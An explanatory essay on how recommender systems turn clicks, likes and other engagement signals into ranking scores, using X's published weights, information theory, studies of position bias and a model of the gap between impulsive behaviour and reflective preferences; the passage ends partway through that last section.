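# How recommender systems reduce human judgement to clicks, ratings and other signals, and what is lost

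## How does a recommender system turn what people do into a score?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, films or products, for a particular person. Social networks, news sites, streaming services and online shops use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually works without a query, which is much of why it is useful. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of news, since people cannot search for an event before they know it has happened.

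Ideally, a recommender system would order items by their value, meaning how good an item is for a user by that user's own considered judgement. No system can observe value directly, so the software predicts signals and orders items by those predictions. A signal is any recorded response that a system can compute with, such as a click, a rating, forty seconds of watching or a survey answer. Each signal serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. How well this works depends on the proxies and on the arithmetic that combines them.

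### From a pool of candidates to a list

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes much of its code. When a user opens For You, the main feed, the software can't examine every post on the network quickly enough, so it first collects a pool of candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found a pool of about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from accounts that the system selects using models of the user's interests. Filters remove posts that the user has already seen, that are too old or that have safety flags.

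For each candidate, a prediction model then estimates separate probabilities that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The model is trained on logs of what people did with earlier posts.

A list needs an order, and a row of separate probabilities does not supply one. The ranking formula does, by turning the row into a single number. Its core is typically a weighted sum, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms:

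score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives to that action. Production formulas often include hundreds more terms and adjustments for context.

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the screen. The software logs what the user does with them, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. This feedback loop provides plenty of new data about posts the model ranked high but very little about posts it ranked low, because hardly anyone saw those.

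*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) points out that two of these steps, predicting and weighting, differ in kind. The platform can check a prediction that a user will reply against its log of what the user did. The weight it gives a reply is "a judgment made by the platform", and no log entry can show that a reply is worth five likes.

### An example with two posts

Suppose a system is choosing which of two posts to put at the top of someone's feed. Post A is a photo of a friend's new puppy, and Post B is an argument about parking charges. The system scores each post using a formula with three terms. All the numbers in this example are invented.

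| Action | Chance for post A | Chance for post B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 8% | 1 |
| Reply | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Report | 0.01% | 0.1% | −50 |

Post A scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.245. Post B, the parking argument, scores 0.08 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.28. Post B scores higher because of its replies.

If the weight of a reply is lowered from 5 to 3 and everything else stays the same, post A's score drops slightly, to 0.225, and post B's falls to 0.18, so post A, the puppy, ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 4.125. The posts, the user and the forecasts are the same in both cases. Only the value the company places on a reply compared with a like has changed, and that value expresses, as a number, a view about what is good for users (or for the company).

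The sum also makes every action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. With the first set of weights, a rise of five percentage points in the chance of a like exactly offsets a fall of one point in the chance of a reply, regardless of the post or what the reply would have said.

The two posts in the example have close scores, though, and a change of weights does not always reshuffle a whole feed. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. They then swapped in the weights that X published in 2026, which cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. The old and new orders had a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means identical. They also tried 2,083 different weightings, and 1,489 of them gave a correlation of 0.95 or above. Presumably a post likely to draw replies is often likely to draw likes as well. If so, the exact weights matter mainly when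 posts have close scores, and the bigger judgement is which actions to count.

### What counts as a signal

Likes, replies and reports are a small part of what a company can record. Cunningham and colleagues sort the measures that platforms use into six categories.

| Category | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to use the service, over days or months | Daily active users, number of sessions |
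| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for the item itself, the same for every viewer, with a clear good and bad end | Spam score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about the overall experience, or about the user's general attitudes | Satisfaction with the service |
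| User control | A setting that governs what the user will see later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

The distinction between engagement and controls can be confusing at first. A like is a button, but it counts as engagement because other people can see it and it does not directly set what appears next. A report counts as a control, even though filing one may not change the reporter's own feed.

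Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, though they add other terms, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items. Many companies ultimately want retention, but it is hard to include in a ranking formula because the formula scores individual items, while retention is measured per user over weeks or months. Someone who comes back on Thursday may have seen hundreds of items since Monday, and the log doesn't show which one brought them back.

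For this reason the common remark that platforms "maximise engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can have an objective:

- the topline goal of a team or of the whole firm, such as daily active users or revenue;
- a goal over six to twelve months, for which the company compares its users with a holdout group that does not get the new features;
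- the measures that decide whether a new feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks;
- the ranking formula, which works on predictions about single items.

A company whose main goal is retention can still rank items by clicks if it believes that clicks today lead to visits next month.

In principle, a company could set the weights without relying on judgement by choosing those that produce the most retention. In practice this is hard. It would take many large, long experiments, so a company can test only a small part of the possible weightings. Data from ordinary use are more plentiful but biased, because users who reply a lot differ from users who do not in ways that nobody has recorded. The workshop found no consensus on the best method. Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to judge whether retention is the right goal.

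### The revealed-preference assumption

Engineers assume that an item with a high score is good for the user, but the calculation doesn't show this. They rely on an idea that economists call revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from what a person does. If someone picks an apple over a pear, an observer concludes, without asking, that they prefer the apple. By the same reasoning, a person who watched a video to the end wanted to watch it, and a person who blocked an account did not want its posts. X (2026) relies on this assumption in the notes to its code, where it explains that negative weights push down "content the user would likely dislike".

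The assumption is that an action shows what the person wanted at that moment, and that what they wanted is a fair guide to what is good for them by their own judgement. The first part can fail when someone taps something by accident, and the second when they want something in the moment that they wouldn't judge to be good for them.

There is good evidence that the assumption is at least useful. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the service and came back less often, and the difference lasted for months or years. At Twitter, which began such a comparison in 2016, the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feed also used many other terms and the chronological feeds often had quality filters.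 But users on the chronological feed were less active at every platform that reported such an experiment.

It is less clear how far this supports the second part of the assumption. Returning to a service is better evidence of value than clicking on a headline, because people who return already know what they got last time. But returning is still behaviour, and it shows value only if people come back to what they judge to be good for them.

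Companies have changed which behaviour they count. Modern recommender systems date from the 1990s, and early ones asked users for their opinions. GroupLens, a 1994 system for internet discussion groups, had readers score articles from one to five. Most people do not bother to rate things, but clicks can be recorded automatically for every user, so they give a model far more data to learn from. However, users click on an item before seeing it, so a click is weak evidence that they liked it. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, which is measured while the viewer is finding out what the video is like. According to the company's account, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run.

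Participants at the workshop had noticed the same pattern more widely. Long engagements were more strongly associated with retention than short ones, and so were actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment, saving an item or following its author. The trend has therefore been towards actions that take more effort, which refines the assumption on the view that such choices reveal more.

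### X's formula in 2026

X has published the most detailed account of a current recommender system. It released code in 2023 and 2025, then replaced it with a new repository on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised an update every four weeks. The January code omitted the weights, and researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that it was of little use for understanding how X works.

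The notes to the release of 15 May 2026 describe the ranking model, Phoenix. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and X adapted it from xAI's language model Grok-1. Phoenix takes the user's history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the candidate posts, and predicts how likely the user is to take each action on each post. A weighted sum of the probabilities for a post gives its score. Engagement is therefore both the model's evidence about the user and what it predicts. X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, so people there no longer write down what makes a post relevant.

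The weights followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest list in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. In *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) reports the same figures for the main positive actions.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by private message | 5 each |
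| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Click on an outside link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of people who have reported it. X added this correction the next day, after many readers took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. The predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so for an average post the report term subtracts less than 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds. The weight for reports is large so that such a rare event can affect the score.

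X has kept changing the weights. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, describes the latest one, from early December 2026, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. By Mick's count, the weight of "not interested" has gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in at most five steps. The penalty has still shrunk relative to a like, from 86.4 times the size of a like's weight to 78.7 times, because the weight of a like has risen proportionally more, to 0.708. In a weighted sum, only these ratios affect the order.

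Reports differ on how many actions the model predicts, mainly because the number has grown. X's notes from May list fifteen, eleven positive and four negative ("not interested", block, mute and report). By August the formula had separate weights for three ways of sharing a post. In December Mick counted 31 scores. Not all of them affect the ranking, since bookmarking a post and finishing a long video both have a weight of zero.

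They also differ on whether the weights are public, because "weights" has two meanings. The weights in the formula are public. The neural network's weights are the trained parameters that turn a user's history into probabilities, and X has not published those of the live model, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release. In May, X supplied a miniature trained version with two layers. An outsider can therefore look up how much weight the formula gives a predicted reply, but cannot work out which posts X expects a given person to reply to.

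The weighted sum does not fully determine the ranking either. Phoenix scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so the score cannot reflect whether the user has just seen four similar posts. Antipov describes two later steps that compensate for this. A multiplier shrinks with each further post by the same author, down to a quarter, and a separate program reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Posts from accounts the user does not follow also have their scores multiplied by 0.75. Bekavac and Mayer had found the same 0.75 in the 2025 code, as a default that X could override in production. They also caution that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs.

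## What does a click leave out?

When someone clicks on a recommended item, the system logs the account, the item, the time, and perhaps the device and the item's position on the screen. It doesn't log the reason for the click. An article about a minister's resignation gets the same kind of entry whether someone opens it because they are interested in politics, because the headline made them angry, because they doubt the story and want to check it, or by accident while trying to scroll.

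In mathematical terms, a signal is a function that takes a person's state of mind and circumstances and returns a recorded event. The function is many-to-one, so different states can return the same event, and nobody can tell from the event alone which state produced it. A missing click is just as ambiguous, because the person may have disliked the item, never looked at it, or learned all they wanted from the headline.

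A measurement can be useful even if many different situations produce the same reading. A thermometer reduces the motion of countless air molecules to one number, and that number is enough for deciding whether to take a coat. A click's usefulness to a recommender system depends on how much information it retains about the item's value to the user.

### How much one click tells

Information theory offers a way to measure what a click leaves out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system shows a user 1,000 items and the user values half of them. The user clicks on 12% of the items they value and 8% of the items they don't.

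| | Click | No click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Not valued | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 clicks, 60 fall on valued items. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages:

P(valued given click) = (0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6

Without the record, the best estimate of the probability that the user values a given item is 0.5. A click raises it to 0.6, and no click lowers it to 440/900, or about 0.489.

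To turn these shifts into an amount of information, one needs a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question the standard measure is entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the answer is yes. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. After a click, p is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.971 bits. After no click, p is 0.489 and the entropy is 0.9996 bits. A click follows 10% of the time, so the average uncertainty left after looking at the record is 0.1 × 0.971 + 0.9 × 0.9996, or about 0.997 bits, which is only about 0.003 bits less than before.

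This difference is the mutual information between value and clicks, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, applied the same measure to ratings and called the unit "preference bits". The figure in the example is low partly because clicks are rare. A click removes 0.029 bits of uncertainty about value, but nine times out of ten there is no click, and that removes almost none.

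The example stipulates the 12% and the 8%, but a platform's log shows only that this user clicks on 10% of items. An engineer might notice that the user clicks on 12% of some kinds of item and 8% of others, but the clicks wouldn't show which kind the user values. The engineer has to assume that more clicks mean more value, which is the revealed-preference assumption again.

### Why no computation can restore it

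Let V stand for whether the user values an item, R for the record, and Z for anything that a computer works out from R, whether a simple average or the output of an enormous neural network. If Z depends on V only through R, the three form a chain, V → R → Z, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; R)

Nothing computed from the record alone can hold more information about value than the record does. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains why. Renaming the events one for one leaves the information unchanged, and merging them can't increase it. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) points out that although processing can't "create information out of thin air", it can still make a calculation feasible or reduce the effect of noise.

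The inequality applies only when the computer works from the clicks alone. If the computer also reads the article's text or the user's answer to a survey, Z can contain information about V that the clicks lack. The inequality therefore rules out recovering that missing information with a better model of the same clicks, but not with richer data.

Information can be lost when a click is logged, or later, when engineers prepare the training data. The reason for the click, for example, never reaches the log and can't be recovered afterwards. A log may show that a viewer left a ten-minute video after twenty seconds, but if the training label is just "clicked" or "didn't click", the model learns nothing from how long the viewer stayed. Engineers can reverse this second kind of loss as long as the company keeps the log.

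### Noise and systematic error

A single click is weak evidence, but platforms have billions of them. The extra clicks help with random errors, such as a slipped thumb or a phone call that interrupts someone about to tap. These raise the count about as often as they lower it, so they average out over many clicks. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which shift the count in the same direction every time.

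A variation on the invented example shows how large the difference can be. Everyone now agrees about which items have value, so the system can show each item to many people and count the clicks. In one version, people click on every valued item at a rate of 12% and on every other item at 8%. In the other version, half of the items without value have teasing headlines and get the same 12% as valued items, while the rest get only 4%. Items without value still average 8%, so the two versions are identical for a single viewing, with the same 0.6 and 0.003 bits. The table gives the share of items that the best possible guess would sort correctly.

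| Viewers per item | No teasing headlines | Teasing headlines on half the items without value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 75% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

With teasing headlines, accuracy stops rising at 75%. Three-quarters of all items have a click rate of 12%, but a third of those have no value, and more clicks only measure the 12% more precisely. The information about value levels off at about 0.31 bits instead of rising to 1. If the teasing headlines had a click rate of 15%, the system would rank those items first, and more data would make this wrong order more certain.

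### Why people click

A click doesn't record the reason for it, so researchers have to ask. For *What clicks actually mean*, Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer watched 56 people browse the news and asked what clicking and not clicking meant to them. They found 30 distinct cognitive, emotional and purely practical considerations, and concluded that "interest" is too crude a word for them. Notes on an earlier talk about the project, *Beyond Clicks* (2014), list proximity, impact, recognition and curiosity among the main ones. The American Press Institute's *Why we click on news stories* adds that people opened stories that gave them something to talk about. Much of the benefit of those stories comes later, in conversations that aren't logged. The sample of 56 people, all in the Netherlands, is enough to show that the reasons vary, but not how often each one explains a click.

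In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Americans screenshots of Reddit's r/popular feed, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. Each participant then saw one of the posts they had picked and ticked their reasons for picking it. About 46% said it felt personally relevant, 26% that it didn't seem exaggerated or misleading, and 25% that it looked well made. A third wrote in another reason. One person wrote "I was curious about the cat", and others said that the post was interesting or funny, or that they wanted to see the comments.

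People's reasons for passing over a post show that a missing click doesn't always mean dislike. Of the 84 people who wrote in their own reason, 24 were tired of politics, 11 got everything they needed from the title, 8 had seen the post before and 5 found it too sad. If a model were trained on these choices, all 48 would count as evidence against the post, even though the post had been useful to the 11 who needed only the title.

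Accidental clicks are easier to count when people are asked about them. *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 87 people as they chose films from an imitation of Netflix's home page. Participants explained most of their choices, and more than half of those explanations mentioned the poster. They could also report that they had clicked on the wrong film. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) reanalysed the free-browsing part, removing those mistakes and keeping 2,375 of roughly 2,430 choices. An error rate of about 2% is small, and random slips average out. But the participants used a mouse and a large monitor, and slips may be more common or less random on a phone, where people scroll and tap with the same thumb.

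A system that can't tell why someone clicked on or liked a post has to interpret every click or like the same way, usually as a request for more of the same. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), an interview study of young adults, one participant described liking a single post about a conspiracy theory and then getting a lot of similar posts they didn't want. This anecdote shows how a wrong guess about someone's reason can affect their feed, but not how common the problem is.

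### Before and after the click

In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied two states between wanting an item and not wanting it, both of which are counted as success in a log of clicks. They define hesitation as being unsure and having to spend effort to decide. Tolerance is when someone tries an item out of curiosity and carries on with it after realising that they don't want it.

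Zou and colleagues began with two surveys on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, and received 5,556 and 2,879 usable responses. Most questions described a specific situation, such as opening a product page and then doing nothing else, because people answer questions about abstract states unreliably.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I have hesitated over something recommended to me | 94% |
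| Opening a product page and going no further means I wasn't truly interested | 90% |
| Skimming a video far more than usual means I wasn't truly interested | 88% |
| I feel frustrated, or that I wasted time, when a long look ends in disinterest | 59% |
| If this kept happening I would eventually leave the platform | 70% |

The 94% is the share of people who have ever hesitated, and it could be just as high if they hesitated over one click in a thousand. The answers about leaving are people's predictions about themselves, and the yes-or-no wording invites agreement. Software developers may also think about recommendations differently from other people. In behavioural data, which is more informative about clicks themselves, 54% of the users who clicked through to an item's details went no further.

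In logs from Taobao, a shopping platform, and Kuaishou, a short-video app, users with many clicks that led nowhere in one week were more likely to be less active the next. That fits the idea that tolerance drives people away, but users who were already losing interest would produce the same pattern.

Zou and colleagues tested a stricter way of counting clicks on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. The platform's ranking model had treated every click as a full positive example. In the test, a click counted in full only if the viewer watched a larger share of the video than their own average. The model treated the other clicks as negatives for two groups of 80,000 users, and as positives with a reduced weight for two other groups. Over seven days, the share of users who came back the next day rose on average by 0.67% and 0.36% in the first two groups and by 0.15% and 0.58%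 in the other two. Total viewing time fell in three of the four groups.

The gains are modest and the data are noisy. Daily changes ranged from a 1.82% fall to a 2.70% rise, and judging by that spread, none of the four averages is clearly different from zero on its own. The evidence for a gain is stronger when the groups are combined, since all four averages and 21 of the 28 daily figures are positive.

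Whatever improvement the new label brought in this experiment came from viewing time, which the platform already logged but had not used in the old label. The log still doesn't record why a viewer leaves early. Someone may stop a cooking video after twenty seconds because it is dull, or because they have just seen the oven temperature they needed. And because some of everyone's viewing must fall below their own average, some views would be labelled "tolerance" even in a feed of excellent videos.

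### The circumstances of a click

A person may open an item on Tuesday and ignore it on Friday because their purpose has changed, even if their opinion of the item hasn't. In the RecGaze study, people browsing freely spent an average of 57 seconds on a screen, while people told to find a particular film spent 12. Both tasks usually ended with a click on a film, but in the search task the researchers had chosen the film, so the click contained no information about the participant's taste.

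Mood changes too. One of Chan and colleagues' participants was "currently avoiding most political content", and a model would have trouble learning that this might be temporary. An account may also have more than one user. If a parent watches crime dramas and a child watches cartoons on the same television, the history looks like that of one person who enjoys both. Separate profiles solve this only when people remember to switch.

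Clicks also depend on what surrounds an item. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment that reached about a million social media users, compared the same advertisements with and without comments underneath. The share of people who clicked the link was 0.228% without comments and 0.016 percentage points higher with them, a relative increase of 7%.

A click also leaves out what else was on offer. It is evidence that someone preferred an item to the others visible around it, but a person facing ten dull films may still pick one. Participants in the RecGaze study could leave a screen without choosing anything. When browsing freely, they did so only about 7% of the time, though this may be partly because they had come to choose films. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) add, in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, that people choose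 only among the options they notice.

### Position on the screen

Researchers have studied position far more than any other circumstance, because it has a large effect and they can randomise it. In the product-search data behind *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026), the click rate fell from 0.165 for the first product in the list to 0.040 for the tenth. The first product may have been better, or people may have stopped looking before they reached the tenth. Researchers can't separate these explanations using an ordinary log, because the system puts the items with the highest predicted click rates at the top.

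Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, used random ordering to separate the effect of an article's position in a list from the effect of its relevance. They worked with a service that recommended research articles, six at a time, to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. Over five months, the service delivered about ten million recommendations and logged 12,543 clicks. For around half of the recommendations, the software shuffled the list before showing it.

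If position made no difference, every slot in the shuffled lists would have had roughly the same click rate. On Sowiport that rate would have been 0.123%, but the top slot got 0.189%, or 53% more. On JabRef the top slot got 1.276% instead of the expected 0.683%, or 87% more. The click rate also fell from slot to slot at about the same pace in the shuffled lists as in the ordered ones. Anyone who saw only the ordered lists would have attributed this decline to the ranking, even though position alone could produce it.

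To test whether a high position makes people think better of an item, Chan and colleagues rotated the same ten Reddit posts through every position and asked participants for ratings as well as choices. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut the odds that people would pick it by about 40%. Its ratings for relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not change significantly, so position introduced a systematic error into choices as a measure of judgement. Only 27 of the 585 participants said that position had influenced them, so asking people for their reasons would not have uncovered the effect.

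Engineers can correct for some of this. The usual method rests on what the field calls the examination hypothesis, which splits a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(person looks at the item) × P(click given that they look)

The first factor is supposed to depend only on position and the second only on the item. To estimate the first, a company shows items in random positions to a small share of users and compares the click rates. If random items in fifth place get half as many clicks as random items in first place, each click in fifth place counts double.

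The random positions are essential, as *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) explains. In ordinary traffic the items lower down are also worse, so comparing click rates attributes the effect of their poor quality to position and leads to overcorrection. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes this error at a site where customers contact professionals. A randomised test showed a much weaker position effect than the company had estimated from ordinary logs, so it had been giving professionals low on the page too much credit for each contact and those at the top too little. The test had only small effects on the number of contacts and matches, which makes the continued use of ordinary logs elsewhere somewhat hard to justify.

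Even a careful correction depends on the hypothesis, and Kang and colleagues found that it fails on pages like Netflix's, where films appear in rows that scroll sideways. The rows on the RecGaze screens were in random order, so films in the top row were on average no better than those in the sixth. Eye tracking let Kang and colleagues compare only films that people had looked at. In the second column, people clicked on 3.9% of the films they looked at in the top row and 1.3% of those in the sixth. The gap was smaller in the third column, and the other three columns on the first page showed no clear difference. Kang and colleagues compare the effect to the trust that people place in highly ranked search results. Another possibility is that people did not consider every film they looked at, since a glance of 60 milliseconds was enough to count as looking. On either explanation, dividing by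 the chance that someone looked does not remove the whole effect of position.

### Adding context to the model

A basic recommender system estimates the probability of a click from the user and the item. A context-aware recommender system also uses circumstances such as the hour, the day, the device, the location, the position on the screen and what the user has just seen. In training, the model learns how the click rate for similar users and items varies with each of these circumstances.

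When the system later ranks new items, it uses the real hour and device, since a person on a train at eight in the morning may want something different from the same person on a sofa at night. But it gives every candidate the same position, so that differences between the predictions come from the items.

Each added variable also spreads the data more thinly. Four parts of the day, three devices and a split between weekdays and weekends already make 24 combinations, and most users have little or no history in most of them. The model has to fill the gaps with what similar people did.

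The larger difficulty is that the variables a system can log are rarely the ones that matter to the user. It can log that the time is eight in the evening and the device is a television, but not that the family is watching together, that one of them has had a bad day, or that they want something short. The time and device stand in for these facts, and, as with a click, many different situations produce the same record. Some of the missing information does leave traces. Given the gap between 57 and 12 seconds in the RecGaze study, a model with access to timing could often tell browsing from searching. But if two people browse at the same speed on the same device, one to cheer themselves up and the other to kill time, the system still logs identical rows for them.

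More context would improve predictions of behaviour. A model given the time of day may learn that people click on celebrity gossip at midnight, and so predict midnight clicks more accurately. But the time is little help in telling whether people value gossip more at midnight or are just too tired to look for anything else.

### A weak signal, repeated billions of times

Despite these gaps, recommender systems trained on clicks clearly work to some extent. Collins and colleagues included a small number of articles picked at random from the whole library. Sowiport users clicked on 0.012% of these, compared with 0.130% of the articles the algorithms chose, a rate about eleven times as high. In the shuffled lists, the article the algorithm ranked as most relevant got 29% more clicks than its slot usually did, so people still noticed what was relevant even though position influenced them. Lazar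 and colleagues, who are critics of these systems, also accept that the models become more accurate with more data on behaviour.

The arithmetic also supports the defenders. In the first version of the invented example, 0.003 bits per viewing was enough to sort 98% of the items correctly once a thousand people had seen each one. A large platform can collect a thousand viewings in seconds. An objection based only on how little one click reveals therefore fails, because a platform can make up for weak signals by collecting many of them.

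A large click log can show that a system predicts clicks. Ranking by predicted clicks will also put valued items near the top if those items draw more clicks than others under comparable conditions. Systematic error enters when that assumption is wrong. Checking predictions against the log can't detect this error, since a model that put every teasing headline first would pass perfectly. Finding out whether the top items have value requires a measure of value that doesn't depend on clicks.

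Large datasets also depend on pooling clicks from many people. Each user sees a given item only once or twice, so the system estimates their opinion of it from the clicks of users with similar histories. This captures what those users have in common. If one user's judgement differs from that of similar users, the system can't distinguish the difference from noise, and averaging removes it along with accidental clicks. A longer personal history helps, but it only shows in more detail what that user tends to click on.

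Counting more clicks does not show why people clicked, either. If a million people open the article about the minister's resignation, the platform can measure the click rate almost exactly, but it cannot tell from that rate whether most of them were interested or furious. It will recommend the next such article to both groups.

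## Why can people's behaviour differ from what they want on reflection?

Even a log that included the reason for every click would only record what people did, and people often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without quite noticing. The host may conclude from the nearly empty bowl that the guest loves chips and wants more, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

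A reflective preference is what a person wants after thinking about it, and this guest would prefer to eat fewer chips. A host who judges by how much the guest eats will always err towards serving too many, so keeping records of every party would only make the host more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem in which the platform is designed only to make its users happy. Any failure in the model therefore comes from misreading users' behaviour rather than from pursuing profit.

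The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to the item on the screen. The forward-looking self, "system 2", decides whether to open the app at all and compares time spent there with other uses of that time. Utility means how well the visit goes by the forward-looking self's standards. Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the pull of the content, or the probability that an item draws the user straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
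- q measures how long interest lasts. After each item, it is the probability that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.

After each item, the impulsive self responds first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user continues to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the forward-looking self takes over, and it leaves if it has had enough.

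While the user still wants to be there, it makes no difference which self is in control, because both would carry on. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

Each of these items brings v on average and takes up time worth W, so together they contribute (v − W)/(1 − q).

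Once the user has had enough, further items are worth nothing to the forward-looking self but still cost W each. The last wanted item draws the user on to at least one unwanted item with probability p, to at least two with probability p², and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p), and they cost pW/(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

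expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, the user stays away, and utility and session length are both zero. If p is zero, there are no unwanted items, and a larger q raises both utility and session length as long as v is greater than W. The revealed-preference assumption then holds, and longer sessions indicate happier users.

### Two sessions of fourteen items

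Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5, so that a wanted item is worth one and a half times as much as the time it takes. The table shows what happens as the pull of the content increases. The last row shows what happens if there is no pull but interest lasts longer.

| Pull (p) | Interest (q) | Expected session, in items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
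| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

As p rises from 0 to 5/6, sessions grow from 10 items to 15 while the user's utility falls from 5 to 0. Just beyond 5/6, the forward-looking self expects visiting to do more harm than good, so the user quits "cold turkey". A platform that treated longer sessions as a sign of success would have no warning that the user was about to leave.

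Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a platform changes only p to make sessions as long as possible, it always leaves the user with zero utility, because sessions keep getting longer until the user is on the point of leaving.

The two rows with 14-item sessions show why the platform can't detect the problem from average session length. In one, the user wanted ten of the items and got stuck for another four, while in the other, the user wanted all fourteen and gained seven times as much.

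An analyst who trusted the model could tell those two rows apart by how much session lengths vary around the average, but this doesn't work in general. A session is the sum of its wanted and unwanted parts, so swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. If v is 3, content with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 has a utility of 16, and content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 has a utility of 1, but the platform would record the same pattern of sessions for both. The formula for session length also doesn't contain v, so as long as people visit, session lengths carry no information about how much each item is worth to them.

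Whether people visit depends on v, so return visits can reveal something about v that session lengths can't. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) proposes a related approach, observing people's behaviour over a longer time to tune algorithms towards what they think they should do.

### When pull and value rise together

So far v has stayed fixed while p changed, so a stronger pull could only lower utility. In practice, content that is hard to stop watching is often also more enjoyable by the forward-looking self's own standards. Suppose that v is 1.5 + 0.4p, with W and q still at 1 and 0.9. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, because the gain in value outweighs the loss from the extra unwanted item. It then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, when the average session is nearly 19 items. Sessions get longer as p rises throughout this range, so higher engagement indicates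 higher utility only up to p = 0.5.

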